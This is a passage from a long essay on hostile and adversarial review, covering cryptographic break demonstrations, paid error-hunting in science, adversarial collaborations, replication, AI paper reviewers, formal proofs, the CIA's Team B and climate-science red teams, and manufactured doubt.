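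A company could also demonstrate that it can break a cryptosystem without explaining how. In elliptic curve cryptography, a user picks a secret number *d* and publishes *Q* = *dG*, the sum of *d* copies of a fixed point *G* on the curve. Calculating *Q* from *d* is easy, but finding *d* from *Q* should be infeasible. Outsiders could use a published rule to turn next week's lottery numbers into a point *Q*, so that nobody could know its *d* beforehand. If the company then announced the right *d*, anyone could verify it with a single calculation, and the answer would reveal almost nothing about the method.

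This test works only if the company can carry out the attack. The best published general method takes about 2^(*b*/2) steps on a curve of *b* bits, or 2¹²⁸ steps for 256 bits. An attack that reduced this to 2¹⁰⁰ would refute the curve's security claim but would still take too much computation to run. The company could answer challenges on smaller curves instead, as Straznickas and Weis did with HAWK-256. A correct answer for a 192-bit curve, which should take about 2⁹⁶ steps, would be strong evidence of a new method, but would not show how well that method works at full size.

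Zero-knowledge proofs could reveal a little more. They let someone convince others that a statement is true without showing them why. A company could prove, for example, that it has a program that finds *d* for 50 randomly chosen points in fewer than a certain number of steps. Unlike a bare answer to a challenge, this proof would rule out that the company had just used an enormous amount of computing power. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the program, so it would be practical only for small curves.

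If the attack has a complete mathematical proof, the company could in principle write that proof in Lean and then prove in zero knowledge that Lean's checker accepted it. Outsiders would then learn that a fast attack exists without learning what it is. They would still need to know exactly which problem the attack solves, which is one of the facts the companies are withholding. The method also fails for attacks that depend on unproven assumptions, as many in cryptography do.

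A simpler step would at least make the companies accountable later. They could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their full report, a short string of characters that nobody can match to a different document. When they release the report, anyone could recalculate the fingerprint to confirm that the companies had not altered it. The fingerprint's date would also show that they knew about the weakness by then. Their joint statement mentions neither a fingerprint nor a demonstration, and gives no date for publishing the findings.

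## Hostile review of scientific claims

A scientist's confidence in a new result is weak evidence that the result is correct, for the same reason that Babbage's confidence in his cipher was weak evidence that it was secure. Like cryptographers, philosophers of science have long recommended testing a claim by trying to refute it.

### Severity

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that observations can refute a general theory but cannot prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", however many white swans have been seen. He therefore thought a successful prediction supports a theory only if it comes from a genuine attempt to refute it. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton listed "organised scepticism" among the norms of science. He meant that scientific institutions make doubt a duty, so a scientist who is fond of a theory has colleagues whose job is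 to question it.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects that Popper gave no way to tell a severe test from an easy one. He relied only on deductive logic, so he could never show that a false theory would probably have failed a given test. Mayo (2006) calls the result a "bait and switch". In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, Mayo (2025) argues that data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false.

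A strong red team meets the same requirement. If a team has a 95% chance of finding any flaw that would refute a security claim, a flawed system has a 5% chance of passing. QinetiQ, by contrast, approved Nimrod reports it had not read, so its review could not have found flaws in them.

Researchers can run a weak test without realising it. Suppose a drug does nothing, and they look for a benefit in 20 separate groups of patients, using a statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate. They have a 64% chance of finding an apparent benefit in at least one group. *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) points out that a claim based on this kind of search may still be true, but the researchers would be right for the wrong reason. It also insists that a test is severe only in relation to a particular claim. Three weeks of attacks by amateurs may severely test whether amateurs can break a system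 in that time, but they hardly test whether a government can.

Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, distinguishes well-tested claims from probable ones. An AI system whose safeguards survive a strong red team has passed a severe test, but it probably still has a universal jailbreak if nearly all such systems do. The severity of the test is a good way to judge the red team's work, but someone deciding whether to rely on the system also needs to know how often such systems turn out to be flawed.

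### Paying critics to find errors

Journal referees provide a weak test by this standard. They miss most of the errors that experimenters plant in papers, and they seldom examine the data or code. Others may find a serious mistake only by luck. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that European governments used to justify cutting public debt. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student trying to reproduce it for a class assignment, discovered that a key calculation left out 5 of the 20 countries it should have included. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error but maintained that their overall conclusion was sound.

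In 2020 a group of psychologists tried paying people to look for errors in a manuscript. Nicholas Coles and three co-authors offered one that they were ready to submit to a journal. *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) describes how the organisers randomly drew five critics from 22 volunteers, each with a different expertise, such as statistics or the reproduction of calculations. Each critic received $200 and had three weeks and full access to the study's materials, data and code. Ruben Arslan, who had been sceptical of Coles's research plans, acted as the neutral judge.

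The organisers also promised a donation to charity for every critical error: $100 for a problem that might invalidate a conclusion, $20 for a minor problem in reproducing the calculations, and $10 for anything easily fixed. The critics sent in 107 reports, in which Arslan counted 18 separate critical errors. Five were major, including two previously unknown limitations of a key experimental manipulation. The stipends and donations came to $1,660, or about $330 for each major error. Coles and his co-authors held the paper back and began a new study.

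That is cheap compared with the cost of an experiment, but a typical review would probably cost more. Tiokhin told Trial and Error that the critics were happy to be paid for something they would normally do for free. The organisers hadn't planted any errors, so nobody knows how many real ones the critics missed, and Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that a scientific red team "can be done". They would have preferred to involve the critics from the beginning. Once Coles had collected his data, he could fix a faulty manipulation only by running another experiment.

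The organisers decided against offering critics co-authorship, because a critic whose report was harsh enough to stop publication would have lost the reward. AI developers create a similar conflict when they hire evaluators who need the developer's goodwill for their next job.

ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern, pays reviewers to look for errors in influential published papers. Nature Careers' *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that reviewers earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious the errors are. Authors receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. The programme started in February 2024 with 250,000 francs and planned 100 reviews over four years, an average of 2,500 francs per review.

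Cryptographers can attack a published cipher without asking its designers, but ERROR requires authors' consent because its reviewers need data and code that often only the authors have. By August 2024, it had consent for 17 of the 134 selected papers. In a letter published in July 2025 in *The ERROR project*, programme leader Malte Elson wrote that ERROR had completed four reviews, far behind the pace it needed.

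One of the four reviews found a major error that affected a core conclusion. The paper, by Eric Hehman and colleagues, linked the use of lethal force by US police to racial bias in the surrounding region. ERROR (2025) recommended a correction, and Hehman discussed the finding openly. One paper in four is consistent with a true rate of such errors from about 1% to 81%. The rate for all influential papers may well be higher than ERROR measures, because authors who have lost their data or doubt their results are less likely to volunteer.

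ERROR's first review shows how hard it is to correct every mistake. Russell Poldrack of Stanford checked a tenth of the studies in a literature review by Jan Wessel and found minor mistakes. Wessel's trainees then rechecked all the studies. According to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, they found more mistakes and made new ones. Wessel estimated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had both made the same error and so missed it. A separate simulation, described in Nature Careers, gave a 96% chance that at least one error of any kind remained.

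Elson, Hussey and colleagues, in *ERЯOR*, plan to compare the price of these reviews with the cost of leaving errors in place, including later grants for research built on them. The consequences can be serious in medicine, where flawed trials can spread into clinical guidelines and systematic reviews. The initiative Audit Clinical Evidence reported 139 research integrity violations in its first two audits of clinical trials, and 26 clinical guidelines and 94 systematic reviews had cited the flawed trials, according to the introduction to *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026). Two audits cannot show how common such trials are.

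Finding an error does not correct it, just as reporting a software flaw does not fix it. ERROR has publicised a case in which researchers warned journals in 2019 about serious concerns with 172 clinical trials. More than five years later, the journals had retracted 22 of them.

### Adversarial collaboration

Critics who check a paper can find mistakes in it, but they can't settle a dispute between two theories whose supporters each run experiments that suit them. In an adversarial collaboration, the rivals design one study together:

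1. They look for predictions on which their theories disagree and record how much each prediction matters to each theory.
2. They agree on the method and on which results would count as a pass, a failure or neither. They register these rules before anyone collects data.
3. Researchers with no stake in either theory carry out the experiment and analyse the results.
4. The group publishes the outcome, and each side can add its own interpretation.

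Anthropic and the US government had taken none of these steps before their dispute over Fable 5.

The best-known example is the Cogitate study of consciousness, which Lucia Melloni and other scientists began planning in 2018. It compared two theories of how the brain produces experience. Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find this network mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), developed by Stanislas Dehaene and others, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. GNWT's supporters call this broadcast "ignition" and think it depends especially on the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

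*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan for six neutral laboratories to follow. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with fMRI, which locates brain activity well, and 102 with MEG, which tracks its timing. The other 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls. To avoid fitting the analysis to the results, the researchers refined their methods on a third of the sample and tested the predictions on the rest.

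| Question | IIT's prediction and the result | GNWT's prediction and the result |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person is seeing? | Best at the back of the brain, with no gain from adding prefrontal data. The results agreed | In the prefrontal cortex. They could read the type of image there, but generally not which way a face was turned |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image. Some electrodes showed this, but information about a face's orientation faded after half a second | One burst when the image appears and another when it vanishes. The first burst occurred, but the second was generally missing |
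| Which regions synchronise? | Face and object areas with early visual areas, for as long as the image lasts. Any link was brief | Face and object areas with the prefrontal cortex, briefly. The registered measure found no such link, but a second measure did |

The missing second burst is the strongest result against either theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted two bursts. This absence would mean little if the method could not detect such a pattern, but the same analysis found it at ten electrodes in visual areas. Those detections served the same purpose as planted flaws. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* adds that prefrontal sites responded strongly when the same images appeared, so weak signals are an unlikely explanation for the missing burst.

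IIT's failure on synchronisation is less conclusive. In the second analysis, only four patients had suitable electrodes for testing its predicted link for faces, and four for objects. The corresponding tests of GNWT used 19 and 14 patients. The tests with fewer patients could more easily have missed a real but uncommon link. The registered measure was also sensitive to noise, as Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge.

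IIT's supporters wrote in the study's supplementary discussion that the results corroborated their overall claim. They counted the first two predictions as successes and conceded the third. But the registered rules did not treat the first as critical for IIT. Since a failure would have done the theory little harm, the success should count as only weak support. The supporters also concluded that consciousness does not need the prefrontal cortex. The study is weak evidence for that, because the researchers recorded brain activity but did not switch the region off to see whether experience continued.

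GNWT's supporters published their own interpretation of the data, and the consortium declined to name a winner. The New York Times (2025) reported that the project ran into the kind of conflict its organisers had hoped to avoid. In September 2023, after the first results became public, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience.

Ferrante and colleagues had expected that theorists might keep the mathematical core of a theory and change only their account of where in the brain it operates. That would let both theories survive, much as a developer can keep a product on sale by narrowing its security claim. But anyone can see such a retreat by comparing the new version with the registered predictions. The rivals have also continued to work together. Tononi and Lionel Naccache, a GNWT supporter, are among the scientists behind *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace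 and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which describes planned tests of the theories in monkeys and mice. Researchers can interfere with animals' brains in ways they cannot with people's, so they may be able to test directly what a region is needed for.

### Replication and reanalysis

Most scientific claims will never be tested by two rival camps over seven years. Repeating the experiment is a less expensive test. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of these, 97 had originally reported a statistically significant effect. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the repeat studies should have found them again, but only 35 did.

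In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, using samples about five times as large on average. They found an effect in the same direction in 13, and the average effect was about half its original size. Some failures may be due to chance or differences between participants, but the two projects suggest that many of the original tests were not severe, because so many of the effects they supported did not appear in larger or stricter tests.

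Reanalysing old data is even cheaper, but it gives the critic a lot of freedom in choosing a method. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. A hostile reviewer could therefore try several reasonable methods and report only the one that makes a result disappear, just as an author can select a method that produces the result. Tom Hardwicke, in an article that ERROR recommended, argues that people who test a result's robustness should also register their analyses in advance.

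The US defence research agency DARPA funded a project called SCORE to find a faster alternative to replication. Hundreds of scientists worked on it and built AI systems to predict which studies would hold up, according to The New York Times (2026). These predictions could help funders choose which studies to repeat, but they are made before anyone attacks a claim, so a good score does not mean that a paper has passed a test.

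### AI reviewers

Language models can now read a whole paper and write a referee's report on it. *OpenAIReview*, an open-source tool, does this for about $4 a paper, according to *Just Ask the Model*. Companies sell similar services to authors, but they do not document how their systems work, and they warn customers not to treat the services as a replacement for peer review. The Unjournal, which hires people to evaluate research, aimed to pay an average of $450 per evaluator in 2025.

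*Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* describes a project in which GPT-5 Pro judged papers on the same criteria as The Unjournal's human evaluators. The comparison can show whether a model would give authors similar advice, but not whether it finds errors. Human referees overlook so many errors themselves that a model could agree with them perfectly and still miss the same ones.

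Guijin Son and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SPOT from 83 papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction, and asked models to find the errors. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched the known ones. It made about 15 unmatched reports for each correct one, although some of those may have been real errors that nobody had noticed. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are no guide to current tools. A seller who wants to show that its AI reviewer works should still publish both percentages.

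Even a good reviewer can produce mostly false alarms when serious errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers have a serious error, and an AI reviewer detects 80% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound papers. It will flag 40 flawed papers and 95 sound ones, so about seven in ten of its warnings will be wrong. An author who receives a false alarm privately before publication can dismiss it quickly, but if a company publishes the accusation, the author may have to defend a sound paper in public.

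A codebreaker can prove a break by using the recovered key, but a reviewer who reports that a statistical method is unsuitable cannot prove it in the same way, so someone has to judge the report. Arslan had to read 107 reports on one paper to decide which were critical. If a model writes thousands of reports overnight, judging them will take many more people.

### Proofs that a computer can check

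Mathematicians can avoid much of this judging by writing a proof in a language such as Lean and letting a program check it. Experimental sciences cannot do the same, because a program can check a trial's arithmetic but not whether the patients took the drug.

In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof depended on long computer calculations. After years of work, a panel of 12 referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. Hales then led a project to write the whole proof in a form that computers could verify, and his team finished it in 2014.

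A proof checker rejects invalid steps no matter who wrote them, so a proof it has accepted doesn't need to survive hostile reviewers. If the checker works correctly, the remaining danger is that the proof establishes something other than what people think. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A theorem that contains such a subtraction can be true in Lean but false as a mathematician would normally read it. A theorem can also have conditions that contradict each other, in which case it is true but never applies to anything.

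This kind of mistake can begin with the original statement of a problem. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of a problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Aristotle had proved the problem without that condition, a version that followed from a known result. The proof was correct, but mathematicians were interested in the harder version.

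People therefore still have to check that the formal statement, and every definition it uses, means what was intended. This is usually much less work than reading the proof. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, asked for a computer check of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he had lingering doubts and thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. Johan Commelin led a team that completed the check in July 2022. The team also proved simple facts about its definitions in Lean, so that mathematicians could see that the theorem's terms had their usual meanings.

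## Whether every field should adopt the standard

The argument for hostile review in every field starts from the fact that authors everywhere miss their own errors. Friendly review does not catch enough of them. Even the *BMJ*'s referees missed most of the errors planted in test papers. The errors that survive can do harm, as when European governments relied on Reinhart and Rogoff's paper to justify cutting public debt. It seems odd that a finance ministry can rely on a calculation without the outside scrutiny a bank would require for a cipher.

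But hostile review works well in cryptography partly because ciphers meet four conditions:

- One counterexample refutes the claim.
- Other people can check a break cheaply and repeat it.
- Attackers gain only if their findings are true.
- Users can wait for the result.

Other kinds of claim meet fewer of them.

| Claim | One counterexample refutes it | Cheap to check | Attackers gain only from the truth | Delay is bearable |
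|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cipher resists a stated attack | Yes | Usually | Mostly, because others soon expose a false break | Usually, while an older cipher still works |
| A drug reduces deaths | No | Reanalysis is, but a new trial is not | No | Often not |
| A historical event had a certain cause | Rarely | Only for the documents | No | Usually |
| An event has a 70% chance of happening | No | Only afterwards | No | Only until the event |

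A drug can save many lives even if some patients who take it die, so a critic has to show that the trial was biased or the data were wrong. An investor who has bet against the manufacturer's shares can profit from such criticism even if it is mistaken. Delaying a drug can also cause deaths. If 90% of drugs at a certain stage work, each working drug would save 1,000 lives a year, and hostile review takes a year, then the review causes an average of 900 deaths per drug. Even if it caught every drug that didn't work, those drugs would have to kill more than 9,000 people each, on average, for the review to prevent more deaths than it caused.

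One discovery can refute some historical claims, just as one successful attack can refute the claim that a cipher is secure. Archaeologists who excavated a Norse settlement in Newfoundland in the 1960s disproved the claim that no European reached America before Columbus. Claims about what caused the First World War can't be refuted this way, and nobody can rerun the events of 1914 to test them. Critics can still check how a historian used the evidence. For a libel trial in 2000, the historian Richard Evans and two assistants spent about two years comparing David Irving's books on Nazi Germany with the documents Irving cited. They showed that he had repeatedly distorted his sources, and the judge agreed.

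A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance is not wrong if the day is dry. It should rain on about 70 of 100 such days, but nobody can count until the days have passed. Before then, critics can attack only the data and the reasoning. Hostile review of forecasts therefore depends more on who the critics are and who judges them.

### Team B

In 1976 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board persuaded the CIA to let outsiders compete with its analysts in estimating Soviet military strength. The agency's director, George H. W. Bush, approved three panels with access to secret intelligence. Two examined air defence and missile accuracy. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet strategic aims and became known as Team B. Team B acknowledged in its report that the organisers had deliberately chosen members who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than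 the intelligence agencies did.

Team B's sponsors had good reason to want the CIA's estimates challenged. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had shown in 1974 that American officials repeatedly underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would deploy in the 1960s. Team B also sensibly criticized the CIA's analysts for concentrating on counting weapons and tending to assume that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. Warsaw Pact plans released after the Cold War confirm that Soviet commanders prepared to fight a nuclear war.

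Team B's own estimates fared badly when Anne Hessing Cahn's *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment* (1993) compared some of them with what happened. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. Another problem is that no search can refute a critic who treats missing evidence as a sign of concealment. The panel found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a way to detect submarines without sound, but it thought this absence hard to understand and suggested that such systems might already be in service.

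The official estimates were also wrong, but they were too high, not too low as Team B claimed. In 1989 an internal CIA review found that estimates made every year from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. A useful red team in 1976 would have argued that the estimates were too high, but the organisers had made that almost impossible by choosing only people who thought they were too low.

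A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that Team B had represented only one segment of opinion. Pipes replied in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986) that the panel's job had been to present the alternative case, and that official estimates later moved towards its view. His description of the job is fair, but the later estimates were too high, so they do not vindicate the panel. Checking the panel's bomber forecast took about eight years, and by then the United States had begun a military build-up that several panel members had campaigned for.

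### The climate red team of 2017

In April 2017, Steven Koonin, a physicist and former energy under-secretary in the Obama administration, proposed a red-team review of climate science, citing the use of red teams in national security. A red team would criticise a published assessment, a blue team would answer, and the two would exchange documents until they had little left to add. A balanced commission, led by people from outside climate science, would then hold hearings on what remained in dispute. The whole process would be public. The climate scientist Judith Curry supported the idea and reprinted his article in full (Curry, 2017).

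Koonin gave an example of what a red team could catch. A 2014 US government assessment stated that North Atlantic hurricanes had become more intense and more frequent since the early 1980s. He accepted that this was literally correct but objected that it left out comparable decreases in the decades before 1980, which one of the assessment's main sources discussed. The example is a good one because anyone can check it by reading the source.

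Many scientists thought they had already done what Koonin was asking for. In Eos, Eric Davidson, who led the American Geophysical Union, and Marcia McNutt, who led the National Academy of Sciences, wrote that researchers had challenged the consensus thousands of times while it was forming. Those researchers had tested whether the sun, volcanoes or growing cities could explain the warming. Changes in the sun were too small and too cyclical to explain it, and measurements from remote ocean buoys reduced any distortion from cities. *"Alternative Facts" about Climate Change*, an opinion article in Scientific American, added that a workshop Koonin had run for the American Physical Society three years earlier had failed to undermine the basic findings.

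Curry argued that scientists had nothing to lose from a red-team exercise if the consensus was as strong as they believed. Majkut (2017), in *Can a Red Team Exercise Exorcise the Climate Debate?*, also urged them to see a properly run exercise as an opportunity. But testing a claim can do harm even when the claim survives. An article in The Conversation acknowledged that earlier political attacks had strengthened climate science by provoking further research, but objected that they had also used up resources and delayed action.

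The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then planned a version in which the government would choose the critics. Under a draft announcement from November 2017, quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Here's The EPA Press Release Announcing The "Red Team/Blue Team" Climate Debate*, the EPA would set up the red team, and the scientists who wrote the latest national climate assessment would form the blue team with their supporters. William Happer, a Princeton physicist who argues that more carbon dioxide is good for the planet, recruited candidates at Koonin's request. Happer said that over half of the candidates belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, but he would not name them.

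A former official told Bravender (2018), in *White House called Pruitt’s climate plans ‘out of control’*, that EPA administrator Scott Pruitt wanted to attack the science behind the "endangerment finding", the agency's 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The agency's climate regulations depended on that finding. White House aides complained that nobody had consulted them about the red-team exercise. They put it on hold in December, and it never took place.

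### The Energy Department's report of 2025

In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five critics of mainstream climate science to write a report: Koonin, Curry, John Christy, Roy Spencer and the economist Ross McKitrick. They agreed on condition that no government official would edit their conclusions. Christy, Curry and colleagues (2025) state in *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* that the government kept to this condition. The five started in early April and had until 28 May to produce a draft.

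The five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the climate. They argued that climate models generally exaggerate recent warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that warming may do less economic damage than commonly believed. They wrote that they chose topics that recent assessments had played down or left out. That is a reasonable way for a red team to work, but it produces one side of an argument. Wright nevertheless wrote in his foreword that the report "faithfully represents the state of climate science today".

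More than 85 scientists replied with over 400 pages within the 30-day comment period. *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025) summarises their objections. Christy and colleagues had seen "no obvious acceleration" in sea-level rise in US tide gauges taken together, but had given no statistical analysis. The scientists cited analyses that did find an acceleration. Christy and colleagues had also used the US Corn Belt to show that models predict too much warming, but it covers less than 1% of the planet, and land-use changes there have offset much of the warming. The scientists wrote that across the Northern Hemisphere, models are as likely to predict too little warming in a given area as too much.

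The rules of cryptography do not transfer to climate models. Recovering one key is enough to break a cipher, but a climate model that is right about the planet will still be wrong about some regions, such as the Corn Belt, so a critic who is free to choose the region will always find an error.

The scientists' reply had weaknesses too, and its contributors acknowledged that they had probably made errors. Roger Pielke Jr., who studies disasters and climate policy, faulted both sides in *Science is Not Team Sport*. He thought that on his own subjects, extreme weather and emissions scenarios, the government's report was fairly strong and the reply was weak. Dessler and Kopp defended the scenarios, saying that researchers design them to cover a wide range of possible futures. Pielke objected that studies had most often used a scenario with very high emissions. Both points can be true, since researchers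 can rely too much on the highest scenario even when the range is sensible.

Pielke was less persuasive when he attacked the reply's statement that a lack of statistically significant trends "does not mean that changes are not occurring". He pointed out that the UN's climate panel defines a change as something researchers can identify. But a test can miss a real change, just as a red team can miss a real flaw. Suppose a rare kind of storm strikes 85 times in 50 years, and the true rate then rises by 20%. A standard comparison with the next 50 years would detect the increase only about one time in four.

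Koonin told The Japan Times (2025) that the reply looked like exactly the discussion he had hoped for, and the newspaper reported that Curry also welcomed it. But Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, criticized the wider reaction, accusing climate scientists and professional societies of "whining and posturing" and of offering very little serious criticism. The two sides never reached the later exchanges and hearings that Koonin had proposed in 2017, and there was no commission to decide even the narrow disputes, such as the one over tide gauges.

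The department told the public that its own researchers had reviewed the report. E&E News' *DOE sees bigger role for climate contrarians, records show* reports that comments from at least two reviewers arrived only days before publication, leaving little time for substantial changes.

### The lawsuits and the repeal

Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees that advise the government to be fairly balanced and to work in the open. In *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, McKitrick (2026) writes that the lawsuit led to the suspension of the DoE group's work. As a Canadian, he found the process baffling because Canadian politicians routinely ask groups of experts for reports.

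In September 2025 the court held that the act applied to the group, but it refused a preliminary injunction. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the final judgment of 30 January 2026 declared that the group had violated the act's rules on open meetings, open records and fair balance. By then the department had released the group's records. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, the court accepted that this had remedied the harm from withholding them. The court dismissed the EPA from the case because it found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the act. The judge did not decide who was right about the climate.

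The EPA cited the report when it proposed to repeal the endangerment finding in August 2025. When it completed the repeal in February 2026, it said it had not relied on the report "for any aspect of this final action" (Waldman, 2026, *Trump sidelines climate contrarians in science rollback*). E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* quotes a footnote that attributes the decision to drop the report to "concerns raised by some commenters". The agency based the repeal mainly on its reading of the law. Meanwhile, the National Academies had concluded that the evidence of harm had become stronger since 2009.

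States, cities and advocacy groups have challenged the repeal in court. On 5 October 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the repeal, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. It had not yet considered whether the repeal was lawful. Because the EPA abandoned the scientific argument, the judges may never have to assess the five authors' claims.

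### Assigned and sincere dissent

Wright and the organisers of Team B both recruited people who sincerely disagreed with the official view. They could instead have told some of the official analysts to argue the other side. The Catholic Church long used this method when it considered making someone a saint, requiring an official known as the devil's advocate to argue against the candidate, whatever he privately believed.

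Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, combined the results of laboratory experiments on devil's advocacy. Participants typically made a business decision after receiving either an expert's recommendation alone or the recommendation and a critique of it. Those who received the critique generally made better decisions. The evidence was less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan based on opposite assumptions.

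In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Berkeley psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues reported that groups produced more and better ideas when a member really held the minority view than when a member was assigned to argue it. This was true even when the assigned critic happened to agree with the position. In a related experiment the same year, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

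These results are compatible because Schwenk compared a critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared two kinds of critic. Neither result shows that dissenters are usually right, and original ideas can be wrong. The participants also had no careers or policies at stake. An organisation that can't find a sincere dissenter should probably appoint a devil's advocate, but should not expect the same benefit as from sincere dissent.

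Sincere dissenters often want a particular answer and may have defended it in public for years, a drawback that these experiments could not reveal. This hardly matters in cryptography, because anyone can test whether a recovered key works, whether a rival or a neutral researcher found it. Where critics' findings are hard to check, an organiser needs sincere dissenters from more than one side, but Team B had them from only one side.

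### Manufactured doubt

Critics can also attack a claim they know to be true. In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, questioning the evidence and promising research. An executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) how the companies paid for research and scientific testimony that kept the link in dispute. In 2006 a US federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

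The companies only had to keep raising objections, not refute the link, because even bad objections can succeed with enough attempts. Suppose critics make 100 separate mistaken objections to a sound study, each with a 2% chance of looking fatal to the public. If the chances are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Epidemiologists may need years to answer a false objection, whereas a cryptographer can dismiss a false claim to have broken a cipher by asking for the key.

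A rule that a claim must survive every attack before anyone acts on it favours whoever benefits from inaction. The outcome also depends on which claim has to survive. Tobacco companies demanded conclusive proof that cigarettes cause cancer. If they had needed equally conclusive proof that cigarettes are safe, they would have failed by the early 1950s. Uncertainty about a danger is not evidence of safety, so hostile reviewers should attack both claims and compare how well each holds up.

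Dessler and Kopp write that the Energy Department's report mirrors the tobacco industry's tactics. The Environmental Defense Fund told E&E News that internal emails show the report's five authors understood their aim was to "call into question" the basis of the EPA's position (*DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss*). The comparison is fair as a description of the political use of doubt. It is weaker as a judgement of the five authors, because they had published similar views for years, while the tobacco companies concealed what they knew. A good review procedure should not have to settle whether critics are sincere, since outsiders can rarely prove what a critic believes.

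### Rules for the attackers

Supporters of hostile review can answer that these cases call for stricter rules, since even a dishonest critic can do only limited harm if someone competent checks each finding. Davidson and McNutt effectively listed such rules in 2017 when they asked whether a neutral party would screen team members for conflicts of interest, what evidence the teams would have to provide, and who would check their facts. Koonin's original proposal addressed some of these concerns by including a commission and a public record, but Wright's exercise, in which Koonin took part, had neither.

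The rules need to bind both sides before the review starts, as they do in an adversarial collaboration. Each side should state what result would change its mind, and a neutral judge should check each finding. The organiser should also publish the objections that failed. Otherwise critics can later present a refuted objection as new.

This worked in part for the temperature record. In 2010 the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the quality of existing records, founded Berkeley Earth to reanalyse them. Its funders included a foundation run by Charles Koch, an oil magnate who opposed climate regulation. Muller's team tested the critics' main objections, including the effect of growing cities and the choice of weather stations, and published its data and code. The team found that the land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, much as other groups had reported, and Muller changed his mind.

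Anthony Watts, a blogger who had long argued that badly placed weather stations distorted the record, promised in advance to accept whatever the project found, then rejected the result. The rules did not change his mind, but anyone could compare his promise with what he did.

Muller's project succeeded because its question was narrow and the data already existed. The same approach would work for the dispute over tide gauges, where the two sides could agree on a statistical test and let someone else run it, and for Koonin's complaint about hurricanes, which a judge could settle quickly. Fields that publish their data could adopt adversarial review for similarly narrow claims now, for as little money as Coles's red team cost.

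Rules help much less with a question such as how much climate change will cost the economy by 2100. Critics can find errors in a model's arithmetic, but the answer also depends on future technology, politics and how much weight people give to their grandchildren's welfare. No test that both sides could agree on today would settle it. A government has to decide whether to act before the answer is known. It can set a date for that decision and let critics continue afterwards, just as drug regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approving a medicine.
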